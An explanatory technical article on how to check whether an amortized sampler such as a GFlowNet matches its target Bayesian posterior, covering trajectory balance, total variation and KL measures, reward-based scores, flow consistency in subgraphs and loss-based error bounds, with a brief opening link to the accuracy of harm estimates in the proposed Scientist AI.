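# How to check that an amortized sampler matches its target posterior

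## What the sampler is meant to match and why checking it is hard

An amortized sampler is a neural network trained to make random draws from a probability distribution that would take too much computation to sample exactly. Training takes considerable computation but happens only once, and each draw afterwards takes only a short run of the network. The target is usually a Bayesian posterior, which gives the probabilities of competing explanations in light of the data. For example, a biologist might want a posterior over the ways a cell's signalling proteins could influence one another. The trained network can produce any number of draws, but they may not come from the right distribution.

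Whether an amortized sampler matches its target posterior bears on AI safety. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes a case for Scientist AI, a proposed predictor that has no goals of its own and would also screen risky actions. That case depends on training a network to approximate a Bayesian posterior. If training loses the explanations under which an action would cause harm, the network will output a low probability of harm that looks just like a well-founded estimate.

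### A posterior small enough to write down

Suppose a researcher has repeated measurements of two quantities, X and Y, and wants to know how they depend on each other. There are three candidate answers: no connection, X influences Y, or Y influences X. Each is a directed acyclic graph, meaning a set of points with arrows between them that never form a loop. Bayes' rule needs two numbers for each graph. The prior is the probability the researcher gives it before looking at the data, and the likelihood is the probability of the data if that graph is right. With figures chosen for easy arithmetic:

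| Graph | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood, R | Posterior, R/Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arrow | 0.50 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| X → Y | 0.25 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.4 |
| Y → X | 0.25 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.4 |

Researchers in this field call the product of prior and likelihood the reward, R(x), a word they took from reinforcement learning. The three rewards add up to 0.005. That sum is the normalizing constant Z (physicists say partition function, statisticians say evidence), and dividing by it turns rewards into probabilities:

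p(x) = R(x) / Z, where Z is the sum of R over all candidate objects.

I gave the two arrows equal likelihoods on purpose.

As Deleu (2025) explains in *Generative Flow Networks*, several causal models can often fit the same observational data equally well but disagree about what would happen under an intervention. Picking one of them arbitrarily could lead to an unsafe decision, so we want the whole posterior and not just its best-scoring model.

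Finding R for one graph took a single multiplication, while finding Z meant visiting every graph, which is easy when there are only three. *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, Góis and colleagues, 2022) puts the practical limit of enumeration at five variables, where there are 29,281 graphs. That may be a little pessimistic, since an ordinary computer can get through the about 3.8 million graphs that six variables give. But the paper's own test on real data involves eleven proteins, and eleven variables allow more than 10²² graphs. Dynamic programming can sometimes shorten the work. Eaton and Murphy used it to get exact probabilities for single arrows in protein data of this kind, though the method gives no distribution over whole graphs.

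Texts are harder still to list, because a string of twenty tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10⁹⁴ forms. The list of possible theories may be endless. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier and longer statement of the Scientist AI idea, sets no limit on a theory's length and only lowers its prior by a constant factor for each extra bit of description. According to the paper, enumerating the theories is intractable, and researchers had so far tried the available approximations only on short theories in narrow domains.

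Z is hard to estimate by uniform random sampling because a minute fraction of the graphs or texts may carry nearly all the reward, and nobody knows beforehand where they are. A million uniformly random strings of tokens would all be gibberish, and their average reward would be almost useless for estimating Z. The size of the space would not be an obstacle by itself, since pollsters estimate averages over millions of people from a sample of a thousand. Ratios of probabilities are easy to compute because R(x)/R(x′) equals p(x)/p(x′) whatever Z is. We can therefore easily tell that one graph is twice as probable as another, even when it is very hard to tell whether either is probable.

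### Paying for the search in advance

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the older method for sampling when Z is unknown, relies on those ratios. A program starts from some object, proposes a small change such as adding or deleting an arrow, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that uses only the ratio of the two objects' rewards. If it runs long enough, the chain visits objects with the right frequencies. This can take a very long time, because the chain moves between high-reward regions in small steps and rarely gets across when the objects in between have almost no reward.

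Amortization moves the computation to training. The network learns from the rewards of many objects and then builds each new draw from scratch, so no draw depends on the one before it. Some networks also take the data set or the question as an input and serve for many posteriors, each with its own Z. A picture in *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2023) illustrates why this might help. If a reward function has three known peaks that seem to lie on a grid, a fourth at the empty grid point is a fair guess, and a network that generalizes may put probability there before anyone has evaluated the reward at that point. *GFlowNet Foundations* (Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues, 2021) acknowledges that training would be just as intractable as MCMC if the peaks had no common structure to learn.

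Replacing MCMC with a trained network makes the result harder to check. An MCMC method uses the target in its rule for accepting moves, and running the chain longer brings its draws closer to that target. A trained network has no such guarantee, because if it has learned the wrong distribution, drawing ten times as many samples gives a more precise estimate of that distribution without bringing it closer to the target.

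### How a GFlowNet builds an object

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is an amortized sampler for objects that can be built piece by piece. Deleu and colleagues' program, for example, builds causal graphs, starting from an initial state with no arrows. At every state, the network outputs a probability for each permitted next step, which is either to add a particular arrow or to stop. A mask rules out arrows that are already there or would close a loop. These step probabilities make up the forward policy, P_F. When the program samples the stop action, the current graph is the finished object x, and the program computes its reward, the prior times the likelihood. The sequence of states from the empty graph to x is a trajectory, τ, and its probability P_F(τ) is the product of its step probabilities.

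The trouble is that different trajectories end in the same graph. A graph with k arrows has k! building orders, which for ten arrows makes 3,628,800, and the probability of drawing the graph is the sum over all of them:

q(x) = Σ P_F(τ), over every trajectory τ that ends in x.

Training should push q(x) towards R(x)/Z, but now both sides contain a sum that may be too long to compute. A backward policy, P_B, avoids this problem by running the construction in reverse. Given a graph, it assigns each arrow a probability of having been added last. Multiplying these probabilities along a path back to the empty graph gives P_B(τ | x), a distribution over the ways x could have been built. Designers can train the backward policy or fix it, for instance by making every possible last step equally likely. *Trajectory balance* (Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues, 2022) notes that each backward policy has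 exactly one matching forward policy that samples correctly, so the choice does not alter the target.

Their trajectory balance condition asks that, for every complete trajectory,

Z_θ · P_F(τ) = R(x) · P_B(τ | x).

Here Z_θ is a single number that the program learns along with the network. If we picture the equation as water flowing through pipes, as is usual, the left side is the amount that leaves the source and takes the route τ. The right side is that route's share of the reward at x, which is divided among all the routes that lead to x. The trajectory balance loss is the squared logarithm of the ratio of the two sides, so it is zero when they are equal.

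The proof that balance gives correct sampling takes two sums. First add up the condition over all trajectories that end in one object x. On the left the forward probabilities add up to q(x), and on the right the backward probabilities add up to 1, which leaves

Z_θ · q(x) = R(x).

Summing this over all objects gives Z_θ = Z, because the probabilities q(x) sum to 1 and the rewards sum to Z. So q(x) = R(x)/Z, which is the target p(x), and nobody had to supply Z.

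For example, suppose a graph with two arrows has a reward of 2 and Z is 50. If the forward policy builds the graph in one order with probability 0.03 and in the other with probability 0.01, then q(x) is 0.04, which matches the target probability of 2/50. The condition holds with backward probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4, since 50 × 0.03 = 2 × 3/4 and 50 × 0.01 = 2 × 1/4.

The condition is simpler for text written from left to right, because each string can be built in only one order. The graph of states is therefore a tree, so P_B equals 1 everywhere and the condition reduces to Z · P_F(τ) = R(x). *One Proposal for Every Margin* (2026) uses the same form for its tree of states.

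The proof sums over routes to x, which requires balance on every route, and over objects, which requires it for every object, including those that never came up in training. *Boosted GFlowNets* (2025) therefore makes the guarantee conditional on the training policy being able to reach all valid trajectories. The loss must also reach zero. In *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that a practical run may end with a small nonzero loss, or at a point where the gradient vanishes but the loss is not minimal. In their online tutorial, Bengio, Malkin and Jain (2022) say that the main danger is underfitting, since a trainer can query the reward for as long as the computing budget lasts and need not worry much about overfitting a fixed data set.

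### What a checker has to work with

A sampler trained from a reward function doesn't need a data set, but not having one makes the sampler harder to check. The developers of an image model can hold back some photographs, which are draws from the target, and see how probable the model makes them. A network trained from a reward function comes with no such draws, and anyone who could produce them for a hard problem would have little need of the network. So someone checking the sampler generally cannot draw from the target p, and cannot compute its normalizing constant Z either.

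The checker can still draw as many samples from q as time allows and compute R(x) for any object, whether or not the sampler produced it. *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* (2026) describes this as the typical setting, where rewards are feasible to evaluate but the normalization is not. Often the checker can also compute or estimate q(x). For text, q(x) is the product of the token probabilities. For graphs, the checker can estimate it by drawing several building orders from the backward policy and averaging P_F(τ)/P_B(τ | x) over them. This estimate is unbiased because the backward probabilities cancel in the expectation, leaving the sum that defines q(x). In the two-arrow example, a backward policy that picks either order with probability 1/2 gives ratios of 0.06 and 0.02, which average to the correct 0.04. With millions of orders and a poorly matched backward policy,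 a few orders with large ratios can dominate the average and make the estimate noisy.

From R and q the checker can form the importance weight,

w(x) = R(x) / q(x),

the factor by which a draw from q must count in order to stand for the target. If q draws an object half as often as it should, the object's weight is twice Z. A perfect sampler gives every object the same weight, namely Z. Unequal weights among the draws are therefore proof of an error. Equal weights prove less, since they concern only the objects that came up. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) illustrates how the two can come apart with a target made of rings: a GFlowNet may keep drawing from a part that it already fits well and misrepresent other parts of high probability. When such a part gets almost no probability at all, the failure goes by the name of mode collapse.

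### Three measures of the gap, and an example

Total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to the same event. It equals half the sum of |p(x) − q(x)| over all objects x and ranges from 0 to 1. It is the easiest measure to use, because a TV of 0.1 means any probability computed from the sampler is wrong by at most 0.1.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, averages the logarithm of the ratio between two distributions, and it matters which of them does the averaging:

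Reverse KL: KL(q||p) = Σ q(x) · log(q(x)/p(x))

Forward KL: KL(p||q) = Σ p(x) · log(p(x)/q(x))

With natural logarithms, both divergences are measured in nats. They are zero when q and p agree and positive otherwise. Reverse KL is an average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over the sampler's own draws. This log ratio equals log Z minus log w(x), so a checker can compute everything except log Z. Forward KL also requires draws from the target. When the sum over building orders is hard to compute, one can compare distributions over whole trajectories instead. A trajectory from the target is generated by drawing x from p and then a building order from P_B. Hu and colleagues show that, for both forward and reverse KL, the divergence over objects is never larger than the divergence over trajectories, so the substitution never understates the mismatch.

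How differently these measures treat the same fault is easiest to see in an example with two regions. The target gives probability 0.9 to region A and 0.1 to region B. The sampler gives B one millionth and A the rest, and within each region it gets the relative probabilities exactly right. Its draws from A are flawless apart from being about 11 per cent too frequent, and B turns up on average once in a million draws. Since q(x)/p(x) has a single value throughout each region, the sums reduce to two terms:

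TV = 0.1 − 0.000001 ≈ 0.1

KL(q||p) = 0.999999 · ln(0.999999/0.9) + 0.000001 · ln(0.000001/0.1) ≈ 0.105 nats

KL(p||q) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.999999) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.000001) ≈ 1.056 nats

The forward divergence is ten times the reverse one. In the forward sum, region B's log ratio of about 11.5 is weighted by B's true probability of 0.1. In the reverse sum, the log ratio is just as large in magnitude but is weighted by only one millionth, so almost all of the 0.105 comes from the slight excess of probability in A.

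The gap between forward KL and the other two measures grows as the sampler gives B less probability. If the sampler gave B a probability of 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻⁶, forward KL would rise to about 2.44 nats, while TV and reverse KL would stay the same to three decimal places. If the sampler gave B no probability at all, forward KL would be infinite, but reverse KL would still be −ln 0.9, or about 0.105 nats. If B held a thousandth of the target's probability instead of a tenth, missing it entirely would give a reverse KL of about 0.001 nats.

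## Direct comparison with the target, exact and partial

If a problem has few enough objects, a program can compute both p(x) and q(x) for every one of them and add up the absolute differences. Half the sum is the exact TV. This check will find any lost region, because the program visits every object whether or not the sampler would draw it. Researchers run it on hypergrids, which are grids of cells in two or more dimensions where the sampler starts in a corner, moves one cell at a time and chooses when to stop. They also run it on short sequences, sets of a fixed size, and causal graphs on about five variables.

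### Computing q(x) for every object

The target is computed as in the previous section's table of three graphs, but over a longer list. The sampler's probability for each graph is a sum over the orders in which the graph can be built. A graph with ten arrows has millions of such orders, but they all pass through the same 1,024 partial graphs, one for each subset of the arrows, so the program has to visit each partial graph only once.

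It begins with probability 1 on the empty graph and works upwards by size. When it reaches a state s, it has already added up u(s), the probability that a construction passes through s. It then divides u(s) among the next states according to the forward policy:

u(s′) = Σ u(s) · P_F(s′ | s), over every state s one step before s′

q(x) = u(x) · P_F(stop | x)

One pass gives q for all objects. On a two-dimensional grid, for instance, ten routes lead to the cell three steps right and two steps up, but u for that cell is the sum of two terms, one from the cell on its left and one from the cell below.

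There are 29,281 causal graphs on five variables, and each has at most 20 arrows that can be added, so the pass takes fewer than 600,000 steps. Atanackovic and Bengio (2024), in *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks*, built a benchmark from all graphs with up to seven nodes in two colours, which makes 72,296 states. They could compute the true and the learned distribution in about ten seconds on a graphics processor. They warn that several actions may lead to the same graph with its nodes relabelled, and a program that overlooks this computes q incorrectly.

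Sequences written from left to right don't need this pass, because each can be built in only one order. da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?* that one can compute q(x) exactly in most of the field's benchmark tasks. For long texts, one can still compute q(x) for any one string, but there are too many strings to list.

Even when p and q are known, the choice of measure matters. Atanackovic and Bengio used both the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL that never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69 nats), and the average absolute difference between log p(x) and log q(x). The order of difficulty of their reward functions differed somewhat between the two measures. The two-region example suggests why. Its Jensen–Shannon divergence is only about 0.036 nats. If region B contains a tenth of the objects, the average log difference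 is about 1.25, and most of it comes from B, because the average counts every object equally, however little probability the sampler gives it.

### Causal graphs on five variables

The causal-graph work of Deleu and colleagues is the most relevant of these studies here, because its target was a real Bayesian posterior. They enumerated all the graphs on five variables and computed the exact posterior. They then compared the exact probabilities of graph features, such as a particular arrow or a directed path between two variables, with those their network had learned. The values agreed closely.

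Each of those feature probabilities is a sum over many graphs, so errors can cancel. Suppose that under the target, the arrows X → Y and V → W are both present with probability one half and both absent otherwise. A sampler that includes each arrow independently with probability one half gets both arrow probabilities exactly right. But half of its draws contain only one of the arrows, which never happens under the target, so its TV from the target is 0.5. Agreement on features is therefore weaker evidence about the distribution over whole graphs, though it is good evidence for someone who will use only those features.

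da Silva, de Souza and Mesquita (2024), in *Streaming Bayes GFlowNets*, returned to five-variable graphs with a posterior that keeps changing. Every time a new batch of 200 data points came in, they trained a new network from the previous one and the new data, without going back to the old data. They report that the learned distribution over graphs stayed accurate at each update and that the graph behind the data gained probability, as it should.

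Their results on sets are less reassuring. The samplers had to draw sets of 18 elements out of 24, with probability proportional to a known reward. There are 134,596 such sets. Trajectory balance reached an average TV of 0.21, and training on reverse KL reached 0.13. Squaring the rewards, which makes the target more uneven without changing the number of sets, raised these figures to 0.36 and 0.55, with a large spread between runs. So a sampler can be badly wrong even when the full list of possibilities would fit in an ordinary computer's memory. Posteriors also tend to become more uneven as data accumulate. In the same study, the fit for evolutionary trees of seven species got worse over successive updates, which they attribute mainly to the posterior becoming more concentrated. A good result on a small problem with few data may therefore not carry over even to the same problem with more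 data.

Exact comparison is out of reach on ten variables, which allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ causal graphs.

### The noise floor of counted samples

A checker who does not want to compute q(x) can draw many samples and compare the share that lands on each object with p(x). This is easy to program, but even a perfect sampler will seem to be wrong. Each object's count is a little too high or too low by chance, and TV adds up these misses without letting them cancel. For N equally likely objects and n draws from a perfect sampler, the measured distance comes to about

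TV ≈ ½ · √(2N / (πn)),

as long as each object expects at least a few draws. A four-dimensional grid with eight cells along each side has 4,096 cells. With 100,000 draws each cell expects about 24 and typically misses by about 4, so the measured TV is roughly 0.08 although the true one is zero. Getting it down to 0.01 would take 6.5 million draws. On a space of a billion equally likely objects, a million draws would leave nearly every object with a count of zero, and the measured TV would be about 0.999 for a perfect sampler and a terrible one alike.

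On small problems, a simple remedy is to draw the same number of samples from p itself and repeat the calculation on them. Suppose the 4,096 cells are equally likely and region B consists of a tenth of them. A sampler that never reaches B would then have an estimated TV of about 0.14, against 0.08 for exact draws. The value for exact draws varies by only about 0.001 between runs, so the gap is unmistakable. Without this baseline, someone who sees 0.14 cannot tell how much of it is sampler error and how much is noise.

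### Scores based on reward

On larger spaces, many papers on GFlowNets report how good the sampler's objects are instead of how well their frequencies match. They count the high-reward objects (often called modes) that turned up during training, or average the reward of the best hundred. Another common score, known simply as accuracy, divides the average reward of the sampler's draws by the average reward under the target and caps the result at 100 per cent:

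accuracy = min( mean of R(x) over draws from q / mean of R(x) over draws from p , 1 )

The three causal graphs in the previous section show that accuracy can rank a worse sampler above a better one. Their rewards were 0.001, 0.002 and 0.002, with target probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so the average reward under the target is 0.0018. A sampler that always returns X → Y has an average reward of 0.002 and an accuracy of 100 per cent after the cap, though its TV is 0.6. A sampler that picks all three graphs equally often has a TV of 0.13 but an accuracy of 93 per cent.

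da Silva and colleagues found the same reversal in trained networks. They looked at two GFlowNet variants, called forward-looking (FL) and LED, which supply some learning signal at the intermediate steps instead of only when the object is complete. The theory requires the flow into each finished object x to equal R(x). If the code doesn't enforce this, the training loss can reach zero with

q(x) ∝ R(x) · F̃(x),

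where F̃ is whatever positive function the network happened to learn. In such a case, perfect training guarantees nothing about the distribution. The mistake was not hypothetical. The main author of the LED method confirmed to them by email that his code for the set task had left the requirement out, and said that his other experiments were correct.

They then trained these unconstrained variants alongside an ordinary GFlowNet with the trajectory balance loss. The tasks were to generate sets, bags (sets that allow repeats) and ten-letter DNA strings. Each DNA string's score came from laboratory measurements of how strongly it binds PHO4, a yeast protein. They had no natural way to run the FL variant on the DNA task.

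| Task | LED, unconstrained | FL, unconstrained | Trajectory balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Bags | 100% | 100% | 81% |
| DNA strings (PHO4) | 100% | not run | 97% |

The unsound samplers have perfect accuracy, while the sound one's is mediocre. The unconstrained variants also found more high-reward objects during training. The trajectory balance network came out ahead only in the comparison of probabilities described below.

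*Local Search GFlowNets* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2023) relies heavily on such scores. Its method takes objects that the network has built, undoes the last few steps, rebuilds them, and by default accepts the new version only if its reward is higher. The network then trains on the results, with extra weight on high rewards. For trajectory balance, this raised accuracy on three tasks with 14-letter RNA strings from 22–33 per cent to 57–87 per cent. On a molecule task, five of the eight GFlowNet variants scored exactly 100 per cent, so the capped score could not separate them. These results are good evidence that the method finds diverse, high-reward candidates for biochemical screening, which was the paper's aim, but poor evidence that it matches a posterior, where an explanation with a probability of 2 per cent should come up in 2 per cent of the draws. An exact comparison is feasible on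 one of the paper's tasks, which uses eight-letter DNA strings, because there are only 65,536 of them.

Accuracy also takes a lot of computation, because it requires the average reward under the target, ΣR(x)² / ΣR(x), and both sums run over the whole space. da Silva and colleagues enumerated the sets to compute it. In the two-region example, a sampler that misses region B still has an accuracy of 100 per cent unless B's objects have a higher average reward than A's. A count of modes would be too low, but the checker would have to know how many modes there are to notice, so a later section covers benchmarks with known modes.

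### Log-probabilities on a reference set

If the sampler matches the target, log q(x) equals log R(x) minus log Z, so plotting log q(x) against log R(x) gives a straight line with slope 1. Drawing the plot doesn't require knowing Z. Holeczek, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowState*, interviewed GFlowNet developers at Mila, where the method originated, and built a visual tool around their needs. The paper describes the correlation between log q and log R on a reference set of objects as a typical summary of quality. When an object can be built in many orders, developers estimate q(x) by averaging over backward trajectories, as described in the previous section.

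This check is better than the reward scores because it uses the sampler's probabilities. The reference set can also come from outside the sampler, such as from a catalogue of known molecules, and may then contain objects the sampler would never produce.

The correlation coefficient loses some of that advantage because it measures only whether the points lie on a line, not whether the slope is 1. Suppose one object has a reward of 1,000 and a thousand others have a reward of 1 each. The target gives the first object a probability of one half, but a sampler with q(x) proportional to the square root of R(x) gives it about 3 per cent. The correlation between log q and log R is 1, even though the TV is about 0.47. Fitting a line to the same points and reporting its slope and scatter would expose this error.

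The choice of reference objects matters even more. In the two-region example, a reference set taken only from region A gives a correlation of 1 and a slope of 1, because the sampler is exact there. Objects from B would lie about 11.6 nats below the line. If they made up a tenth of the set, and log R had a standard deviation of 2 in both regions, the correlation would fall to about 0.5 and the second cloud of points would be obvious. A set that covers the full range of rewards and not just the high ones, as Holeczek and colleagues sensibly advise, can still leave out B, because A may contain objects at every level of reward.

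The estimate of q(x) is right on average, but its logarithm is too low on average. In the earlier example of a graph with two arrows and a q(x) of 0.04, a single backward trajectory gives an estimate of either 0.06 or 0.02. The logarithms of these estimates average −3.36, while the logarithm of 0.04 is −3.22. Using more backward trajectories shrinks this gap, which tends to be widest for large objects with many building orders. A plot based on few trajectories may therefore bend because of this gap rather than because of the sampler's errors.

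### Flow consistency in subgraphs

da Silva and colleagues proposed a measure of their own, called flow consistency in subgraphs (FCS), that stays close to TV but needs only small groups of objects. A program picks a subset S of the space and rescales both q and R so that each adds up to 1 within S. Then it computes the TV between the two rescaled distributions. FCS is the average of this number over many random subsets. Z drops out, because rescaling within a subset uses only the rewards of its members.

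Take the three causal graphs again, and a sampler that gives 0.2 to no arrow, 0.7 to X → Y and 0.1 to Y → X. Its TV is 0.3. There are three subsets of size two:

| Subset | Target within subset | Sampler within subset | TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arrow, X → Y | 0.33, 0.67 | 0.22, 0.78 | 0.11 |
| No arrow, Y → X | 0.33, 0.67 | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.33 |
| X → Y, Y → X | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.38 |

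If each subset is equally likely, FCS is about 0.27, close to the true TV of 0.3. FCS is provably zero exactly when TV is zero, provided every subset of the chosen size has some chance of selection, because a sampler with the right ratios inside every subset has the right ratios everywhere.

The rank correlation between FCS and exact TV was 0.99 on their set benchmark and 0.90 on their sequence benchmark, and FCS took up to a thousand times less computation. FCS was also the measure that exposed the flaws in the unconstrained LED and FL variants, and it is an improvement on counting modes. But a high rank correlation shows only that the two measures put the samplers in nearly the same order, and the samplers in the set comparison seem to have had TVs of only a few hundredths. A sampler with a TV that small can't have lost a region with a tenth of the target's probability, so the 0.99 is no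 evidence about how FCS behaves when a sampler loses one.

They also derive a bound. Let N be the number of objects in the space, b the size of each subset and m the number of subsets. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

TV ≤ (average over the m subsets) + (N / 2b) · max |q(S) − p(S)| + √(2 ln(1/δ) / m),

where the maximum runs over all subsets S of size b. It looks like a certificate, but it can't serve as one. In some of their experiments they used 32 subsets of up to 128 objects. With m = 32 and a confidence of 95 per cent, the last term alone is 0.43. Their sets have 16 elements out of 32, which makes about 601 million sets, so the factor N/2b is about 2.3 million. It multiplies a maximum that nobody can compute without knowing the answer already.

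The middle term is never smaller than TV if the subsets contain at most a third of the space. The objects can be split into those with too much probability under the sampler and those with too little. The total surplus in the first group and the total shortfall in the second each equal TV. One of the groups contains at most half the objects, so the b objects with the largest errors in that group account for at least a fraction 2b/N of TV. (If the group has fewer than b members, the subset can be filled with the objects from the other group that have the smallest errors, and the conclusion still holds.) Multiplying by N/(2b) gives TV or more. The inequality would therefore hold without the measured average, and a low FCS cannot bring the bound below TV.

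How well FCS detects a lost region depends on how its subsets are drawn. The derivation of the bound assumes a scheme equivalent to drawing one object from the sampler and the others uniformly from the whole space, but the implementation uses batches of objects produced by a fixed policy. If this policy is the sampler itself, then in the two-region example 32 batches of 128 make 4,096 draws, and the chance that at least one falls in region B is about 0.4 per cent. Without an object from B, every subset lies inside A, where the sampler has all the ratios right, so the FCS estimate is exactly zero even though the true TV is 0.1. A single draw from B would barely raise the estimate. If all objects have the same reward, the subset containing that draw has a TV of 1/128, or 0.008, and the average over 32 subsets is about 0.0002.

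Uniformly random subsets would work much better in that case. About 13 of the 128 objects would come from B, the sampler would assign them almost no probability, and FCS would be about 0.1. Uniform sampling works when objects with substantial reward are common, but among texts they are not. Checking a sampler of texts therefore requires a third source of objects, and finding one is the same problem as finding a good reference set.

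### From small spaces to large ones

Success on a small problem still shows that the loss, the code and the network can produce the right distribution at least once. Mistakes like the missing constraint in the LED code can also be found there with little effort. If a network fails on 134,596 sets, there is no reason to trust the same method on 10¹⁸ graphs. Da Silva and colleagues also prove that some common network designs cannot represent certain targets, however long they train. The next section covers those theorems.

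The opposite inference, from success on small problems to success on large ones, is much weaker, because training on a small problem can cover the whole space. In one experiment, a network trains on a million trajectories over a grid of 144 cells, an average of nearly 7,000 per cell. A million training graphs on ten variables would cover less than one in four trillion of the possible graphs. A network can therefore succeed on the grid by memorizing the answers, but on the graphs it has to infer the probabilities of graphs it has never seen from those of the few it has seen.

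There is decent evidence that networks can do this when the reward has a simple structure. On the 601 million sets, da Silva and colleagues plot TVs of roughly 0.1 or less within 30,000 training trajectories, when the network had trained on at most 0.005 per cent of the sets. But the log reward there is a sum of one number per element, so the network has only 32 numbers to learn, and every element appears in about half of all sets. The target is also rather flat, with nothing resembling an isolated region B. By a rough calculation, an untrained sampler that picked sets uniformly would already be within a TV of about 0.3 of the target.

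Atanackovic and Bengio tested generalization more directly by hiding a tenth of their 72,296 states. They picked graphs with at least six nodes and removed each one along with every graph that could be built from it, so that the network could not fill the gaps from near-copies. Networks trained to imitate the correct step probabilities generalized well to the hidden graphs, and sometimes matched p better than an ordinary GFlowNet that could explore the entire space. As the two researchers acknowledge, the correct probabilities were calculated from all the states, including the hidden ones. The experiment therefore shows that a network can learn the rule behind these probabilities from perfect labels, but leaves open whether it would learn the rule from rewards alone.

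They also varied where the training objects came from. On the harder graph tasks, some choices kept the network from learning p(x) even when no states were hidden, and they call some of these failures "catastrophic". The same networks still predicted rewards reasonably well, including those of hidden graphs. (A GFlowNet's predicted reward for x is the learned flow through x times the probability of stopping there.) Accurate rewards on unseen objects therefore do not prove that the sampling is accurate. The failures did not appear on hypergrids and sequences, both standard benchmarks, and the researchers suggest that those tasks may be less complex. If so, a method can pass the usual small tests and fail on a harder problem that is still small enough to enumerate.

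The share of the space that training covers is also a poor guide by itself. *Generalization and Distributed Learning of GFlowNets* (da Silva, Souza and colleagues, 2025) constructs a case where the network trains on more than 90 per cent of the objects and still learns the wrong distribution. The objects are sets, and the training policy never picks element 1. With sets of three elements out of 32, for example, 29 in every 32 sets lack that element, so training can cover 90.6 per cent of the space. But the network gets no information about the value of element 1. In the paper's experiment, this network's error stayed high, while a network whose training policy sometimes took random steps learned the target. The sets that contain element 1, almost a tenth of the space, correspond to region B here.

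The same paper contains theoretical guarantees about generalization that weaken as building sequences get longer and, in one version, as the target gets more sharply peaked. Both tend to happen as problems grow from a five-variable demonstration to a practical size. The paper also reports numerical guarantees on four benchmark tasks, which it describes as the first non-vacuous ones for GFlowNets. Using 30,000 independent training trajectories, it puts an upper limit below 1 on a network's average FCS. The limit applies to new batches of objects from the same source as the training trajectories. If that source never produces a set containing element 1, the new batches won't contain one either, and the limit can be small for a sampler that is wrong about every such set.

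## What a small training loss proves

The training loss is the easiest evidence to get about a sampler, because the program already computes it at every step. If the trajectory balance loss is zero on every building sequence, the sampler is exact. If the loss is only small on average, theorems bound the sampler's error, but the bound contains a factor that nobody can compute for a hard problem. Developers rarely know even this average, because they see only the losses of the sequences that came up in training batches.

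All of these results concern the log ratio between the two sides of the balance condition,

h(τ) = log( Z_θ · P_F(τ) / (R(x) · P_B(τ | x)) ).

The trajectory balance loss is the square of h, the log of the ratio between the flow a trajectory carries and the flow it should carry. For example, a trajectory that carries 5 per cent too much flow has an h of about 0.05.

### A small loss on every sequence

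The simplest guarantee comes from Lei, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Stable GFlowNets with Probabilistic Guarantees*. They assume that h lies between −c and c on every trajectory, including those that never came up in training, and prove that

TV ≤ 1 − e^(−2c).

The argument follows the proof of exact sampling but allows for a bounded error. Every trajectory's flow is within a factor e^c of its share of the reward, so summing over all trajectories shows that Z_θ is within a factor e^c of Z. Summing over only the trajectories that end at x then gives q(x) ≥ e^(−2c) · p(x) for every object x. TV equals 1 − Σ min(p(x), q(x)), and the sum is at least e^(−2c), so TV is at most 1 − e^(−2c).

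Deleu derived related bounds earlier, also from the largest error on any trajectory. He points out that a network could devote all its capacity to the trajectories that end in one object and balance them almost perfectly. That object's probability would still be R(x)/Z_θ, which is wrong if errors elsewhere have shifted Z_θ.

The assumption is demanding, because guaranteeing a TV of at most 0.1 requires c to be at most 0.053, so no trajectory may be more than about 5 per cent off. Some other losses, such as detailed balance, compare flows at each step instead of over a whole trajectory. For these losses, the exponent in the bound grows with the maximum number of steps, and with 20 steps the same c guarantees only a TV of at most 0.88.

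A large loss, on the other hand, doesn't prove that the sampler is bad. Lei and colleagues consider a tree whose leaves all have the same reward, and a sampler that almost never draws one of them. If the tree has a million leaves and the sampler draws that leaf with a millionth of the correct probability, the total variation distance is about one millionth, but the loss on that leaf is about 191.

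### A small loss on average

Nobody can check every trajectory of a large problem, so Hu and colleagues work with an average. Let μ be the distribution that the training trajectories come from, and let L be half the average of h² under μ. (The half is their convention.) Their theorem limits the symmetric KL, which is the sum of the reverse and forward divergences:

KL(q||p) + KL(p||q) ≤ m · √(2 · C · L).

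The mass factor m measures how far the sampler's distribution over trajectories is from the target's. Under the target, a trajectory τ has probability T(τ) = p(x) · P_B(τ | x), and m is the sum of |P_F(τ) − T(τ)| over all trajectories. This sum is twice the total variation distance between the two distributions, so m is at most 2.

Dividing each |P_F(τ) − T(τ)| by m gives a probability distribution, ν, which Hu and colleagues call the discrepancy distribution. ν(τ) is the share of the total discrepancy that lies on trajectory τ. The coverage ratio C is the largest value of ν(τ)/μ(τ). If a tenth of the discrepancy lies on a trajectory that makes up a thousandth of the training samples, C is at least 100. If some of the discrepancy lies on trajectories that training never samples, C is infinite and the theorem gives no limit.

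The proof is short. Moving from objects to trajectories can only increase the two divergences, and over trajectories their sum is

Σ (P_F(τ) − T(τ)) · log(P_F(τ)/T(τ)).

The logarithm equals h(τ) plus log(Z/Z_θ). The second term is unknown, but it cancels because it is the same for every trajectory and the differences P_F(τ) − T(τ) sum to zero. The rest is at most m times the average of |h| under ν, which is at most m times the root mean square of h under ν. The mean square of h under ν is at most C times its mean square under μ. The latter equals 2L, which gives the bound.

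Combining the argument with Pinsker's inequality, by which each KL divergence is at least 2·TV², removes the mass factor:

TV ≤ √(C · L / 2).

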